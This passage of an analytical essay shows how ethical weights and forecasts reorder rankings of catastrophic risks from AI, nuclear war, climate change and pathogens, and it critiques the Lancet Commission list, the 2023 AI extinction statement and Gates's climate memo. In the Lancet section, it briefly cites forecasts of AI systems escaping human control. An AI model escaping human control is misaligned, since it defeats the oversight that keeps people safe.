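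Anyone who still wants separate weights for poverty and responsibility has to avoid counting poverty twice. Suppose a death counts double if the victim is poor and 1.5 times as much if the victim's country emitted little. An analyst without emissions data might assume poor countries emitted little and rich ones a lot. The table compares the correct weights with the analyst's.

| Country | Weight using income and emissions | Weight using income for both |
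|---|---|---|
| Poor, low emissions | 3 | 3 |
| Poor, high emissions | 2 | 3 |
| Rich, low emissions | 1.5 | 1 |
| Rich, high emissions | 1 | 1 |

The analyst gets two of the four countries wrong because the weight meant to reflect responsibility counts poverty a second time. An analyst could make a similar mistake with political influence. If a measure of well-being already counts powerlessness as making a life worse, an extra weight for powerlessness counts the same disadvantage twice.

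Applying the income weights twice can cause a large error. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 become 16, 4 and 1. Once scaled to average 1 again, these weights raise climate change's score from 105 million to 134 million and lower the nuclear score from 76 million to 69 million. The gap between the two risks more than doubles, even though the facts about the victims are the same.

### Counting only a country's own residents

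Governments often give residents a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0, which is the most unequal weighting possible. Suppose each income group had a single government that counted only the deaths of its own people. The table shows the expected deaths in each income group for the running example, in millions and without income weights.

| Risk | Low-income countries | Middle-income countries | High-income countries | World |
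|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 24.9 | 54.0 | 4.2 | 83 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4.5 | 55.5 | 24.5 | 84 |
| AI | 5.9 | 49.1 | 10.5 | 65 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.5 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 17 |

The low-income government ranks climate change far ahead of the other risks. The high-income government ranks nuclear weapons first and climate change third. The two governments agree on every forecast and give equal weight to every death they count. The high-income government would rank climate change above AI if it gave foreigners' deaths at least 26% of the weight of its own residents' deaths.

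When a country counts only its own deaths, a global disaster can look like a benefit. Carleton and colleagues project that warming will lower the death rate in Berlin but raise it in Accra, so someone who looked only at Berlin could conclude that warming saves lives.

Actual national estimates can differ from the running example in more than where the deaths occur. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* applies the tournament's forecasts to the United States. The result is 0.8 million expected American deaths by 2100 from AI catastrophes and 1.5 million from AI-caused extinction, compared with 1.6 million and 0.3 million for nuclear weapons. AI therefore ranks first, with about 2.3 million deaths against 1.9 million, whereas nuclear weapons rank above AI in the running example.

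The reversal comes from a lower assumed death toll, not from nationality. The American figures match a calculation in which a catastrophe kills a tenth of the population, while the running example assumes a quarter. A lower toll moves AI up the ranking, as it did in the global count. The estimate also seems to treat Americans as no more likely than other people to die in a nuclear war. If such a war killed half of them instead of a tenth, nuclear weapons would rank far above AI.

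*Mapping Australia's Risk Landscape* (2025), by Jessica Graham and colleagues, valued Australia's losses at about $4.45 billion from pandemic risk and about $3.58 billion from nuclear war, according to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*. The pandemic figure is only 24% higher, whereas the simulated global death toll from pandemics was more than twice that from nuclear war. Because the Australian figures measure money and the global ones measure deaths, comparing the two ratios cannot show how well Australia's isolation protects it.

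A measure that cut pandemic risk by a tenth everywhere would be worth $445 million to Australia, which has about one in 300 of the world's people. If everyone else benefited equally and their losses were valued at Australian rates, the measure would be worth over $130 billion to the world, but a government that counted only Australians would refuse to pay $1 billion for it.

Economists call such protection a global public good, because countries benefit whether or not they pay for it. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh cited this free-rider problem as one reason existing institutions are likely to spend too little on reducing extinction risk (Australian Treasury, 2026). Governments can partly solve it by agreeing to share the costs, which is in their interest even if they care only about their own residents.

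There is a reasonable case for a government to count only deaths among its own people. Residents pay the taxes, elect the government and rely on it for protection in a way that foreigners do not. If every government looked after its own people, everyone would have a protector. For large countries, a national count can also justify heavy spending on shared risks. Shulman and Thornley counted only Americans when they argued for their package of measures. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values an American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per head. Jones finds that spending 5% of national output every year could be worthwhile if the danger falls within the next two decades.

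But the argument that everyone has a government to protect them assumes that each government can do so. Ghana's government cannot set the emissions of China or the United States, or stop soot from a distant war. Some governments are also too poor or too weak to prepare for disasters they can foresee. Making each government responsible only for its own people leaves hundreds of millions of people without effective protection, so it is a poor reason for others to ignore them.

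National counting is hardest to defend when a country causes the danger itself. A factory owner may spend more on safety for employees than for strangers, but may not poison the strangers' water. Similarly, a government may vaccinate its own residents first, but it may not ignore foreign deaths when it sets emissions limits, plans the use of nuclear weapons or licenses dangerous technology. Germany's official cost of carbon already follows this principle.

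## How the ranking changes when the choices are combined

Most people hold views on several of these choices at once. The table collects the scores from the running example and adds some combinations of choices. Scores are in millions of average deaths. The income weights count a death in a low-income country four times as much as one in a high-income country. The pathogen column covers only engineered pathogens, except in the row that adds 185 million deaths from simulated natural pandemics.

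| Odds | Choices | AI | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | Pathogens | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Plain count of deaths | 65 | 84 | 83 | 17 | Nuclear weapons |
| Superforecasters | Plain count, with natural pandemics | 65 | 84 | 83 | 202 | Pandemics |
| Superforecasters | Income weights | 65 | 76 | 105 | 17 | Climate change |
| Superforecasters | K of 8 billion | 96 | 90 | 83 | 17 | AI |
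| Superforecasters | Income weights, K of 8 billion | 96 | 82 | 105 | 17 | Climate change |
| Superforecasters | Income weights, K of 100 billion | 445 | 150 | 105 | 27 | AI |
| Experts | Plain count of deaths | 420 | 193 | 83 | 120 | AI |
| Experts | Income weights | 420 | 177 | 105 | 120 | AI |

Each of the four risks ranks first in one of the top four rows, so a reader who knows only that a ranking uses the superforecasters' odds can say very little about which risk will come first.

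### Combining extinction, poverty and age

With equal weights, AI passes climate change when K reaches 4.6 billion and nuclear weapons, the highest-scoring of the other risks, when K reaches 6.2 billion. Income weights, which give priority to the worse off, lower the nuclear score and raise the climate score. AI then passes nuclear weapons at a K of 3.4 billion but doesn't pass climate change until K reaches 10.4 billion, so it needs a higher K to rank first than it does with equal weights.

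The next table shows which risk ranks first, using the superforecasters' odds, for several values of K and three sets of income weights. In the middle column, a death in a low-income country counts twice as much as one in a high-income country, and a death in a middle-income country counts 1.4 times as much.

| K | Equal weights | Low-income deaths count twice | Low-income deaths count four times |
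|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | Climate change |
| 5 billion | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | Climate change |
| 8 billion | AI | AI | Climate change |
| 12 billion | AI | AI | AI |

For incomes of $3,000 and $60,000, the three columns roughly match exponents of 1, 1.25 and 1.5. Exponents near 1 are the easiest to defend for deaths, so the left and middle columns deserve more attention than the right one.

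Age matters even more than income. Heat mostly kills older people. If climate change's victims lose 10 years of life each while the victims of other risks lose 40, its weighted score falls from the equivalent of 105 million deaths to 26 million. Nuclear weapons then rank first and AI second. Climate change stays first only if its victims lose at least 29 years on average.

This is a problem for Jonas because a prioritarian who looks at whole lives gives extra weight to people who die young as well as to people who are poor, and someone who dies of heat at 80 has had a long life. He could ignore age and weight deaths only by income, but he would then need to explain why poverty counts as a disadvantage and dying young does not. Evidence that many of the victims would be children or young adults would help him more.

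### When the odds matter more than the ethics

The table shows how much each change multiplies a risk's score, starting from a plain count with the superforecasters' odds. The K of 92 billion comes from the total view with an extinction risk of 0.2% a year.

| Change | AI | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' odds | 6.4 | 2.3 | 1 | 7.2 |
| K of 92 billion | 6.3 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.6 |
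| Income weights (four to one) | 1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Life-years instead of deaths | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Switching from the superforecasters' estimates to the experts' raises AI's score as much as counting future generations fully. K can be set higher still, and its effect has no upper limit. The income weights can change the scores much less, because most of the world's people live in middle-income countries.

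On the experts' odds, AI ranks first even if extinction counts for nothing, including the 8 billion deaths. When only catastrophes with survivors count, AI scores 180 million, nuclear weapons 149 million and climate change 83 million. For anyone who accepts these odds, the weight given to future generations therefore doesn't change which risk comes first. It does affect the lower ranks, since engineered pathogens pass nuclear weapons once K exceeds 16 billion.

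On the superforecasters' odds, the top three risks lie between 65 and 84 million in a plain count, so modest ethical weights or modest changes in the odds can reorder them. In a weighted average of the superforecasters' and experts' scores, giving the experts only 8% of the weight puts AI first in a plain count, and giving them 11% puts it first with the income weights.

AI would also lead a plain count if its chance of causing extinction were 0.62% instead of 0.38%. That is a small revision for a forecast from 2022, because the same superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Multiplying 0.38% by the same factor gives 1.7%, and an AI score of about 170 million with K at zero.

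### How to test a ranking

A sensitivity test shows how much a result depends on each assumption. For a ranking of risks, it can go as follows:

1. Write down a defensible range for every weight and every estimate before calculating anything, so that the results don't influence the ranges.
2. Change one setting at a time across its range and note which risks change places.
3. Change two settings together, especially when they push a risk in opposite directions.
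4. For each pair of risks that changes places, find the break-even value and ask whether it falls inside the range.
5. Report which pairs keep their order throughout, and the conditions under which the others swap.

The third step matters because effects can cancel out. A K of 8 billion alone puts AI first, and the four-to-one income weights alone put climate change first. When both apply, climate change ranks first, which can't be inferred from either result alone.

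For the extinction weight, the break-even value between risks A and B is:

K = (score of B − score of A) / (extinction probability of A − extinction probability of B)

The scores are calculated with K set to zero. For AI and nuclear weapons, the numerator is 84.4 million minus 65.4 million and the denominator is 0.38% minus 0.074%, which gives a break-even of 6.2 billion. When two risks have nearly the same extinction probability, the denominator is close to zero, and a tiny revision can move the break-even by hundreds of billions, which makes it too unstable to use as a guide.

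In the running example, two of the six pairs of risks keep their order whatever the value of K, from zero upwards, and whichever set of odds is used. AI stays above engineered pathogens, and nuclear weapons stay above climate change. But the income weights can put climate change above nuclear weapons, so only AI's lead over engineered pathogens holds when K, the odds and the income weights all vary. Both groups thought AI was more likely than engineered pathogens to cause extinction, and more likely to cause a catastrophe with survivors. If both risks have the same death tolls and victims, no weighting of the two outcomes can reverse that order. The result also depends on leaving out natural pandemics.

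Because so little of the ranking holds when the choices are combined, a conditional statement is more useful than a list. An example is: "On the superforecasters' odds, AI ranks first if extinction counts for at least 6.2 billion deaths beyond those it causes, or 10.4 billion with strong priority to the poor." Readers can then see what they would have to believe to rank AI first, and can reject that conclusion without redoing the calculation.

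### Which weights are defensible

A weight has to apply to every risk in the comparison. Suppose someone sets K at 5.5 billion but applies it only to AI, because AI is the risk people associate with extinction. AI then scores 86 million, ahead of nuclear weapons at 84 million. But nuclear war could also end humanity, and when K applies to both, nuclear weapons score 88.5 million and rank above AI again.

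The same consideration should not be counted twice. Raising death tolls to the power of 1.5 makes 8 billion deaths eight times as bad as 2 billion, instead of four times. If someone chose that exponent because losing everyone would also mean losing the future, adding a separate K for the lost future would count that loss again.

Values and estimates also need to be kept separate. A person who doubts that AI could kill everyone should lower the 0.38%. Lowering K instead would also reduce the score for nuclear extinction, which that person may have no reason to change. K often contains an estimate too. On the total view, it depends on the value judgment that future lives count fully and on a forecast of how long humanity would otherwise last. Stating the two separately lets someone who disagrees with the forecast keep the value.

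Finally, people should be willing to accept what their weights imply for other decisions. With K at 100 billion, extinction is as bad as 108 billion deaths, so cutting its probability by one in a million is worth 108,000 lives. This implies that a health ministry should close a vaccination program that saves 100,000 people if doing so would achieve that reduction. Anyone who rejects this, even when certain that the reduction is real, has a reason to choose a lower K. A similar test applies to the four-to-one income weights, which imply that a rescue team able to reach only one of two boats should save one person from a low-income country rather than three from a high-income country.

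Jonas and Maya could both pass all of these tests, which catch inconsistency but do not show whose values are right.

### What to do when unsure about the values

One approach is to average across ethical views, as in the earlier example of an average K. Philosophers call this maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Its main weakness is fanaticism, in which a view with enormous stakes determines the ranking however implausible it is. If K is otherwise zero, even a one-in-three-million chance that it is 20 million billion, the figure based on Bostrom's estimate of future lives, is enough to put AI first.

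Another approach is to act on whichever view seems most plausible. This avoids fanaticism, but someone who is 51% confident in one view would ignore all the others.

A donor can also split the money among the ethical views in proportion to how plausible each one is. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant find this intuitively attractive but raise two problems. Splitting gives no guidance when the options cannot be divided, as in the choice of whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. It cannot settle a ranking for the same reason, because first place cannot be divided among the risks. Splitting can also be wasteful. In one of their examples, Jane is torn between a view that favors more births and a view that opposes them. If she gives half her money to a fertility program and half to a contraception program, the effects cancel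 out, whereas malaria nets would have some value under both views.

Kaczmarek and his co-authors therefore propose that imagined representatives of each view bargain with one another. Suppose Maya and Jonas share a budget and value each dollar as shown in the table, which uses invented units.

| Use of the budget | Value per dollar to Maya | Value per dollar to Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| All on AI | 10 | 0 |
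| All on climate change | 0 | 10 |
| Half on each | 5 | 5 |
| All on pandemic preparedness | 8 | 8 |

Neither representative thinks pandemic preparedness is the best use of the money, but both prefer it to an even split. A person torn between their views could reason the same way. Bargaining also limits fanaticism, because a representative does not get a larger share just for claiming that the stakes are astronomical.

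### Rethink Priorities' tools

The think tank Rethink Priorities built a Moral Parliament Tool for comparing such methods. Users choose worldviews, which differ on questions such as whether animals or future people matter and how much risk is acceptable. They give each worldview a number of delegates based on how plausible they find it. The tool scores 19 hypothetical projects by each worldview's standards, and users pick a method for turning the scores into a budget.

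In one test, the researchers modeled the parliament on a 2019 survey of the effective altruism community, with about two thirds of the delegates utilitarian. Following the most popular worldview sent the money to projects against global catastrophes. Averaging split it between AI and the welfare of farmed shrimp, ranked-choice voting favored shrimp, and bargaining spread it widely. Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, used the same tool in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025) and found that the same set of beliefs could send at least 75% of the money to global health, to animal welfare or to catastrophic risks, depending on the method.

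The parliament's results also depend on factual assumptions. When the researchers multiplied the assumed scale of one project against existential threats by ten, it went from performing poorly to winning under averaging and bargaining, but not when members could vote for every option they found acceptable. The researchers had chosen the default scales partly because these gave intuitive rankings, so the tool's default results are weak evidence that those rankings are correct.

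A newer model guides a fund that Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026. The model simulates what each recipient fund achieves, then scores the results under 14 worldviews. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes how the model separates some facts from values. For example, a 50% chance that chickens feel pain is a separate input from how much their pain would matter if they do. A cautious worldview can therefore take into account the risk that helping chickens relieves no pain.

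The examples in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* show how much one setting can matter. Under a worldview that counts benefits more than 500 years away at a tenth of their full value, a biosecurity fund scores about 10³¹, while GiveWell, which recommends health programs in poor countries, scores about 20,000. On its far-future benefits alone, the biosecurity fund would stay ahead until their weight fell from 0.1 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. But when the worldview heavily discounts the most extreme 2.5% of simulated outcomes, the biosecurity fund's score turns negative and GiveWell gets all the funding.

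If a donor gives the optimistic version a 20% chance and the sceptical version 80%, splitting $10 million by plausibility sends $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to biosecurity. Averaging the scores sends all $10 million to biosecurity, because its score in the optimistic version is so large that even a fifth of it far exceeds GiveWell's score.

The fund's allocation is a weighted average of what six methods recommend. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, it favors bargaining methods so that one extreme view cannot dominate the budget. This is a sensible safeguard, but someone still has to decide how much to trust each method. The models also fit some ethical theories poorly. A person who thinks that certain acts are forbidden whatever their results does not score options by how much good they do, and Rethink Priorities describes its versions of such theories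 as proxies.

These tools compare recipients of money, so they cannot rank the four risks. The fund's model does not yet cover climate change, and small changes in how it divides extinction risk between AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons can shift large parts of the budget. A commenter on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* worried that researchers with animal welfare backgrounds had too much influence over the model's many subjective inputs. Davis replied that no organization in the field is unbiased, and that publishing the inputs lets critics identify specific mistakes. Publication does make errors easier to find, but a small team still chooses the defaults most users will see.

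### The worst risk and the next dollar

As with the famine and the virus, the worst of the four risks may not be the best one to spend money on. The table uses the superforecasters' odds, with K at zero, and made-up figures for the effect of spending an extra $1 billion on each risk.

| Risk | Expected deaths | Share prevented by the first $1 billion | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
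| Nuclear weapons | 84 million | 0.1% | 84,000 |
| Climate change | 83 million | 0.05% | 42,000 |
| AI | 65 million | 0.2% | 131,000 |
| Engineered pathogens | 17 million | 1% | 166,000 |

The first billion does the most good if it goes to pathogens, the smallest risk. If a second billion spent on the same risk does half as much good, a second billion for pathogens would prevent only 83,000 deaths, so the next billion should go to AI. The third should go to nuclear weapons, where it would do slightly more good than a second billion for pathogens. Davis points out in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that estimates based on average cost-effectiveness miss these diminishing returns.

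Ethical weights still affect where the next dollar does the most good. With K at 8 billion, the first billion dollars spent on AI is worth as much as preventing 192,000 deaths, compared with 174,000 for pathogens, so AI moves ahead of pathogens. But a large K does not guarantee that reducing extinction risk is the best use of money. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) uses standard models of population dynamics to challenge the view that it is, even for donors who give all generations equal weight.

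The Donor Compass examples also show that a dollar can do less good against a larger risk. Under the worldview that valued the far future, an AI fund scored only about a tenth as high as the biosecurity and nuclear funds, although the tournament's forecasters thought AI was the most likely of these risks to cause extinction. One possible reason is that attempts to make AI safer could backfire. In its 2023 model, Rethink Priorities assumed by default that AI projects had a nontrivial chance of increasing the risk.

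The tournament's participants were more optimistic about spending on AI. Hadshar reports that, both at the start and after the tournament, they said how they would divide three resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on catastrophic risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share every time, except that superforecasters, in their final answers about the $50 billion, gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI.

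The two groups therefore mostly agreed on where extra resources should go, although the experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have seen AI as underfunded at the margin while thinking that nuclear risk deserved more money overall. The wording of the two funding questions could also explain part of the difference between the superforecasters' answers. The $10,000 was for avoiding existential risks, and superforecasters thought AI five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The $50 billion was for avoiding catastrophic risks, and they thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe.

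## What public claims leave unstated

People who announce that one risk is the greatest rarely publish the forecasts and weights behind the claim. Six questions recover most of what is missing:

- Which outcome is the claim about: any large loss of life, the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or extinction?
- What period does it cover?
- Whose losses count, and do some count for more than others?
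- How much does extinction count for beyond the deaths it causes?
- Whose odds does the claim rely on, and when did those people give them?
- Is the claim about which risk is worst, or about where extra effort would do the most good?

Hardly anyone answers all six questions in public. A claim can still be true if some answers are missing, but readers then have to work out which answers would make it true and whether those answers are reasonable.

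### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health answers more of these questions than most. Its co-chairs are Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington.

The Commission put malicious AI use and nuclear conflict followed by famine in a separate top tier because they could cause human extinction by 2100. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists the 15 threats in the tier below. Five are risks to individual health (obesity, high blood pressure, smoking, high alcohol use and unhealthy aging). The others are air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, climate change, the collapse of international health aid, conventional war, income inequality,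 low educational attainment, natural pandemics and poor mental health.

The threshold for the lower tier is one billion DALYs, about twice the toll of Covid. Anderson quotes Kanem as applying it to the losses forecast in the reference scenario, while Dockrill applies it to the losses that policy could avoid. A disease that will cause 2 billion DALYs whatever governments do would meet the threshold in Kanem's version but not in Dockrill's.

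The Commission calls the avoidable losses "amenable" DALYs, meaning the gap between a plausible best and a plausible worst future. The table gives the figures from Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026).

| Threat | Amenable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
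| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

*AI Leads List Of Threats To End Humanity By 2100* (McIntyre, 2026) describes all 17 threats on the list as capable of ending humanity, even though they include smoking and high blood pressure. *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), a post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, claims in its headline that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity. The tournament's forecasters did think so, but this does not follow from AI's total of 10.4 billion being larger than the nuclear total of 9.35 billion. Those totals combine probability with severity, and most of the nuclear total could come from wars that leave billions of survivors.

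### Two kinds of estimate in one list

The figures for obesity and AI come from different methods. In an October 2026 episode of IHME's podcast *Global Health Insights*, Murray explains that for most threats the Commission looked at the best and worst national trends of the past 35 years or so, and asked what would happen if the whole world followed one or the other. Some countries have kept obesity from rising much, while in others it has soared. The 23.1 billion is the difference between those two futures.

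No such record exists for nuclear war or AI. For these, the Commission considered odds given by specialists, ordinary citizens and superforecasters, and did some modeling based on nuclear near misses. According to Europa Press, the resulting figures reflect both how bad the event would be and how likely it is.

The AI figure therefore already includes a small probability, whereas the obesity figure is the difference between two futures, with no probability assigned to either. If the world would end up halfway between the best and worst obesity trends without new policies, then new policies could save at most about 11.6 billion DALYs, slightly more than the 10.4 billion for AI. Obesity's large lead over AI depends on comparing the best future with the worst one rather than the expected one.

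The gap between scenarios also covers a different share of each problem. The best nuclear scenario is presumably one without a war, so the gap covers the whole risk. The climate figure compares 4.4°C of warming with about 1.8°C, so it excludes people who would die from heat even at 1.8°C.

### Why nuclear war costs 70 DALYs per death

The Commission estimates that preventing nuclear conflict would avoid about 133 million deaths and 9.35 billion DALYs. That is 70 DALYs per death, although the average person alive today has about 40 years left to live.

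A convention in IHME's other work probably explains much of the difference. The institute calculates years of life lost by estimating how much longer each person would have lived under the lowest death rates observed anywhere, which imply a life expectancy at birth of nearly 90. Someone who dies at 35 therefore loses about 55 years, wherever they lived. If the average victim of a nuclear war were 35, deaths would account for 7.3 billion DALYs. The other 2 billion or so would have to come from injury, hunger and illness among survivors, which is plausible for a worldwide famine. Deaths alone could account for the whole total only if the average victim were about 19.

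The 133 million is an expected toll, which could come from a 2.7% chance of a war that kills 5 billion people or a 13% chance of one that kills a billion. In the running example, nuclear weapons have an expected toll of 84 million deaths using the superforecasters' odds and 193 million using the experts'. The Commission's figure falls between them, although it could also include smaller wars, which the example leaves out.

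### Whether the AI odds fit the label

Anderson reports that the Commission puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4% according to superforecasters and 3% according to AI specialists. These figures are the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction caused by AI in any way, including accidents and systems that escape human control. But the Commission calls its threat "malicious use of AI", which suggests deliberate harm by a person.

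The Commission's report describes this threat more broadly than the label suggests. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes a passage that includes "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence" among the ways the threat could arise. If the Commission counted such cases, the odds roughly match the threat and only the label is misleading.

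The name affects the ranking, though, because the 10.4 billion DALYs may include harm from AI systems that nobody had told to do harm. If such harm made up more than a tenth of the total, malicious use alone would fall below nuclear conflict.

The probability behind the 10.4 billion DALYs is harder to identify. If the whole total came from extinction, at 55 DALYs per death, the chance of extinction would be about 2.4%, nearer to the specialists' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.4%. If some of it came from catastrophes with survivors, the chance of extinction would be lower. Cribb also writes that forecasters collectively put the extinction risk from AI at 10%, but the Commission is very unlikely to have used that figure, because it would give 44 billion DALYs.

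The odds also date from 2022, around the time the Commission began work. Murray says policymakers at the time laughed at the idea of AI-built bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute has been running a newer panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in 2025 and 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round with separate questions about a catastrophe from any source and one directly caused by AI.

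The list also has no category for a pathogen that terrorists design without AI, or for one that escapes from a laboratory. A pathogen that terrorists design with AI belongs under malicious AI, and a new influenza virus belongs under natural pandemics. The Commission left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made them and it is too early to quantify the danger. This rule is reasonable for a health assessment, but it gives an unmeasured threat the same score as a harmless one. An earlier summary from the Washington think tank CSIS, titled *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, treated malicious AI as a "wildcard" that the Commission had to take into account, so the same rule could have excluded AI too.

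### What the Commission assumes about time, place and future people

Climate change scores lowest of the six threats in the table partly because the count stops in 2100. Murray says that the largest effects of today's emissions will come in the next century. Europa Press adds that the 1.89 billion figure leaves out drought, displacement and harm to mental health. Climate change would overtake nuclear conflict only if the omitted losses were about four times as large as the counted ones, which seems unlikely over 75 years but not over 200. According to Cribb, the Commission also sees climate change as a possible cause of extinction after 2100, which would put it in the top tier of a list with a later end date.

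DALYs give a year of health the same weight in a poor country as in a rich one. More than two thirds of the losses from low educational attainment fall on sub-Saharan Africa, so income weights would raise that threat's score. With the four-to-one weights from the running example, low attainment would rank above obesity if at least 45% of its burden fell in low-income countries and the rest in middle-income ones. This assumes obesity's burden is spread across income groups in the same proportions as the world's population.

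Education also shows that the measured burden of disease can fall without anyone becoming healthier. Women with more schooling tend to have fewer children, and Dockrill reports that slower population growth is one reason education reduces the projected burden. The Commission expects 246 billion DALYs from all causes between 2025 and 2100, or about 0.36 per person per year. At that rate, if better schooling reduced the population by 100 million for 50 years, the burden would fall by 1.8 billion DALYs, almost as much as the whole climate figure.

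A measure of ill health improves when fewer people come to exist, because people who never exist cannot fall ill. It leaves out the healthy years they would have lived. This may do little harm when a minister is choosing between clinics and schools, but it makes the measure a poor basis for comparing education with extinction.

The separate tier for extinction corrects for this by an unstated amount. AI's total is 12.7 billion DALYs below obesity's, equivalent to about 231 million deaths at 55 DALYs each. If policy could remove the whole risk, K would have to be about 58 billion to close that gap using the superforecasters' 0.4%, or about 8 billion using the specialists' 3%. People who value future lives can defend either value. Someone who sets K at zero has no reason to put AI and nuclear war in a separate tier.

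IHME says that the analysis "is not a policy ranking", and Murray says his main message is how many large threats there are. Yet the World Health Summit subtitled the launch "A New Framework for Prioritizing Action", and readers will use a table of avoidable losses to set priorities. But the figures leave out costs, and readers cannot add them together, because someone whose obesity causes high blood pressure and then a stroke may be counted under several threats.

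The Commission's figures support the claims that policy could prevent enormous losses from everyday causes and that nuclear war and AI belong in the same discussion despite their low probability. The ranking of the individual threats has much weaker support.

### The 2023 statement on AI extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

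The sentence names a clear outcome but gives no probability, time period or ethical weight. Its claim is about effort, not about which risk is worst. "Alongside" only puts AI in the same class as the other two risks.

That modest claim does not require a large K. On the superforecasters' odds, extinction from AI accounts for 30 million expected deaths by 2100, or about 400,000 a year, which is roughly two thirds of the number that malaria kills. On the AI experts' odds, it accounts for more than 3 million a year. A danger of that size deserves to be a global priority if useful measures against it exist, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. The signatories had to assume that such measures exist, and the sentence they signed does not name any.

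Leaving out climate change is harder to explain with a single set of weights. Choosing risks by their chance of causing extinction would exclude climate change, but it would also exclude most pandemics. Superforecasters gave natural and engineered pathogens together about a 0.012% chance of causing extinction, a sixth of the chance they gave nuclear weapons. Choosing by number of deaths would put climate change on the list, since its 83 million projected deaths are almost equal to the nuclear total.

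Even with K at zero, the experts' odds produce the statement's list, with AI first, then nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. The simulated toll from natural pandemics would also justify naming pandemics before climate change. A reader could defend the omission of climate change on either basis, or by arguing that governments already treat it as a priority.

The sentence also introduces its two examples with "such as", so they may not be a complete list. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed it, which suggests he did not read it as a judgment against his own cause. The center had kept the text short so that people who disagreed about other dangers could still sign. This brevity helps build a coalition, but it also means two signatories may share no ethical weights.

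Some critics complained that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. That is true of attention in general but less true of a particular budget or regulator's staff, where work on one problem displaces work on another.

### Bill Gates's climate memo

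Bill Gates, who also signed the AI statement, published the memo *Three tough truths about climate* in October 2025, shortly before the UN climate conference in Brazil. He wrote that climate change will have serious consequences, especially for people in the poorest countries, but "will not lead to humanity's demise". He argued that leaders should judge climate policies by how much they improve lives, and that health and prosperity are the best defense against climate change.

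The memo's claim about money does not follow from its claim about extinction. In the running example, climate change has no chance of causing extinction, but it ranks first when deaths in poor countries get extra weight.

Gates's claim about extinction requires him to assume that climate feedbacks and wars over the effects of climate change will not combine to kill everyone. That is a reasonable forecast, since climate experts interviewed for the 2022 tournament also thought the chance was extremely low. But it is less safe to ignore the worst scenarios on that basis, because a 0.01% chance would matter a great deal to someone with a large K.

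The claim about money depends on what additional spending would achieve. Gates told reporters that he would accept an extra tenth of a degree of warming if it meant getting rid of malaria. Bressler's projections imply 74 million more deaths by 2100 with about 4°C of warming than with 2.4°C, an average of 4.6 million per tenth of a degree. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, and at that rate would kill 44 million over the same period. Most of its victims are small children in poor countries, so counting life-years or giving priority to the worse off would widen the gap. Gates would be right to accept that trade if it were available.

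A donor choosing between bed nets and cleaner cement needs to know how many deaths a given sum would prevent if spent on each. The hypothetical trade between ending malaria and avoiding a tenth of a degree of warming doesn't show this, and no donor can make that trade.

Gates also cited a finding by the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab that expected economic growth would cut projected climate deaths by more than half. The projection by Carleton and colleagues, from the same lab, already allows for rising incomes, so halving it would count the effect of growth twice.

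The climate scientist Michael Mann replied that Gates had things backwards, because there is no greater threat to developing countries than the climate crisis. That is hard to support as a claim about deaths in this century. The World Health Organization's figure of 250,000 additional deaths a year from climate change by 2050 is well below malaria's current toll. Mann's claim is stronger if it covers later centuries, or if warming causes much of the poverty, hunger and conflict that other estimates count separately.

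The economist Jeffrey Sachs said there was no reason to set poverty reduction against climate action, since the world could afford both. Sachs is right about what rich countries could pay. But Gates was writing as governments cut their aid budgets, and an official with a shrinking budget has to choose between the two even if the country could pay for both.

Gates's memo does not support Donald Trump's claim that Gates admitted being completely wrong about climate change. Gates called climate change a serious problem that must be solved, and a risk can kill tens of millions of people without threatening the species.

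### The Doomsday Clock

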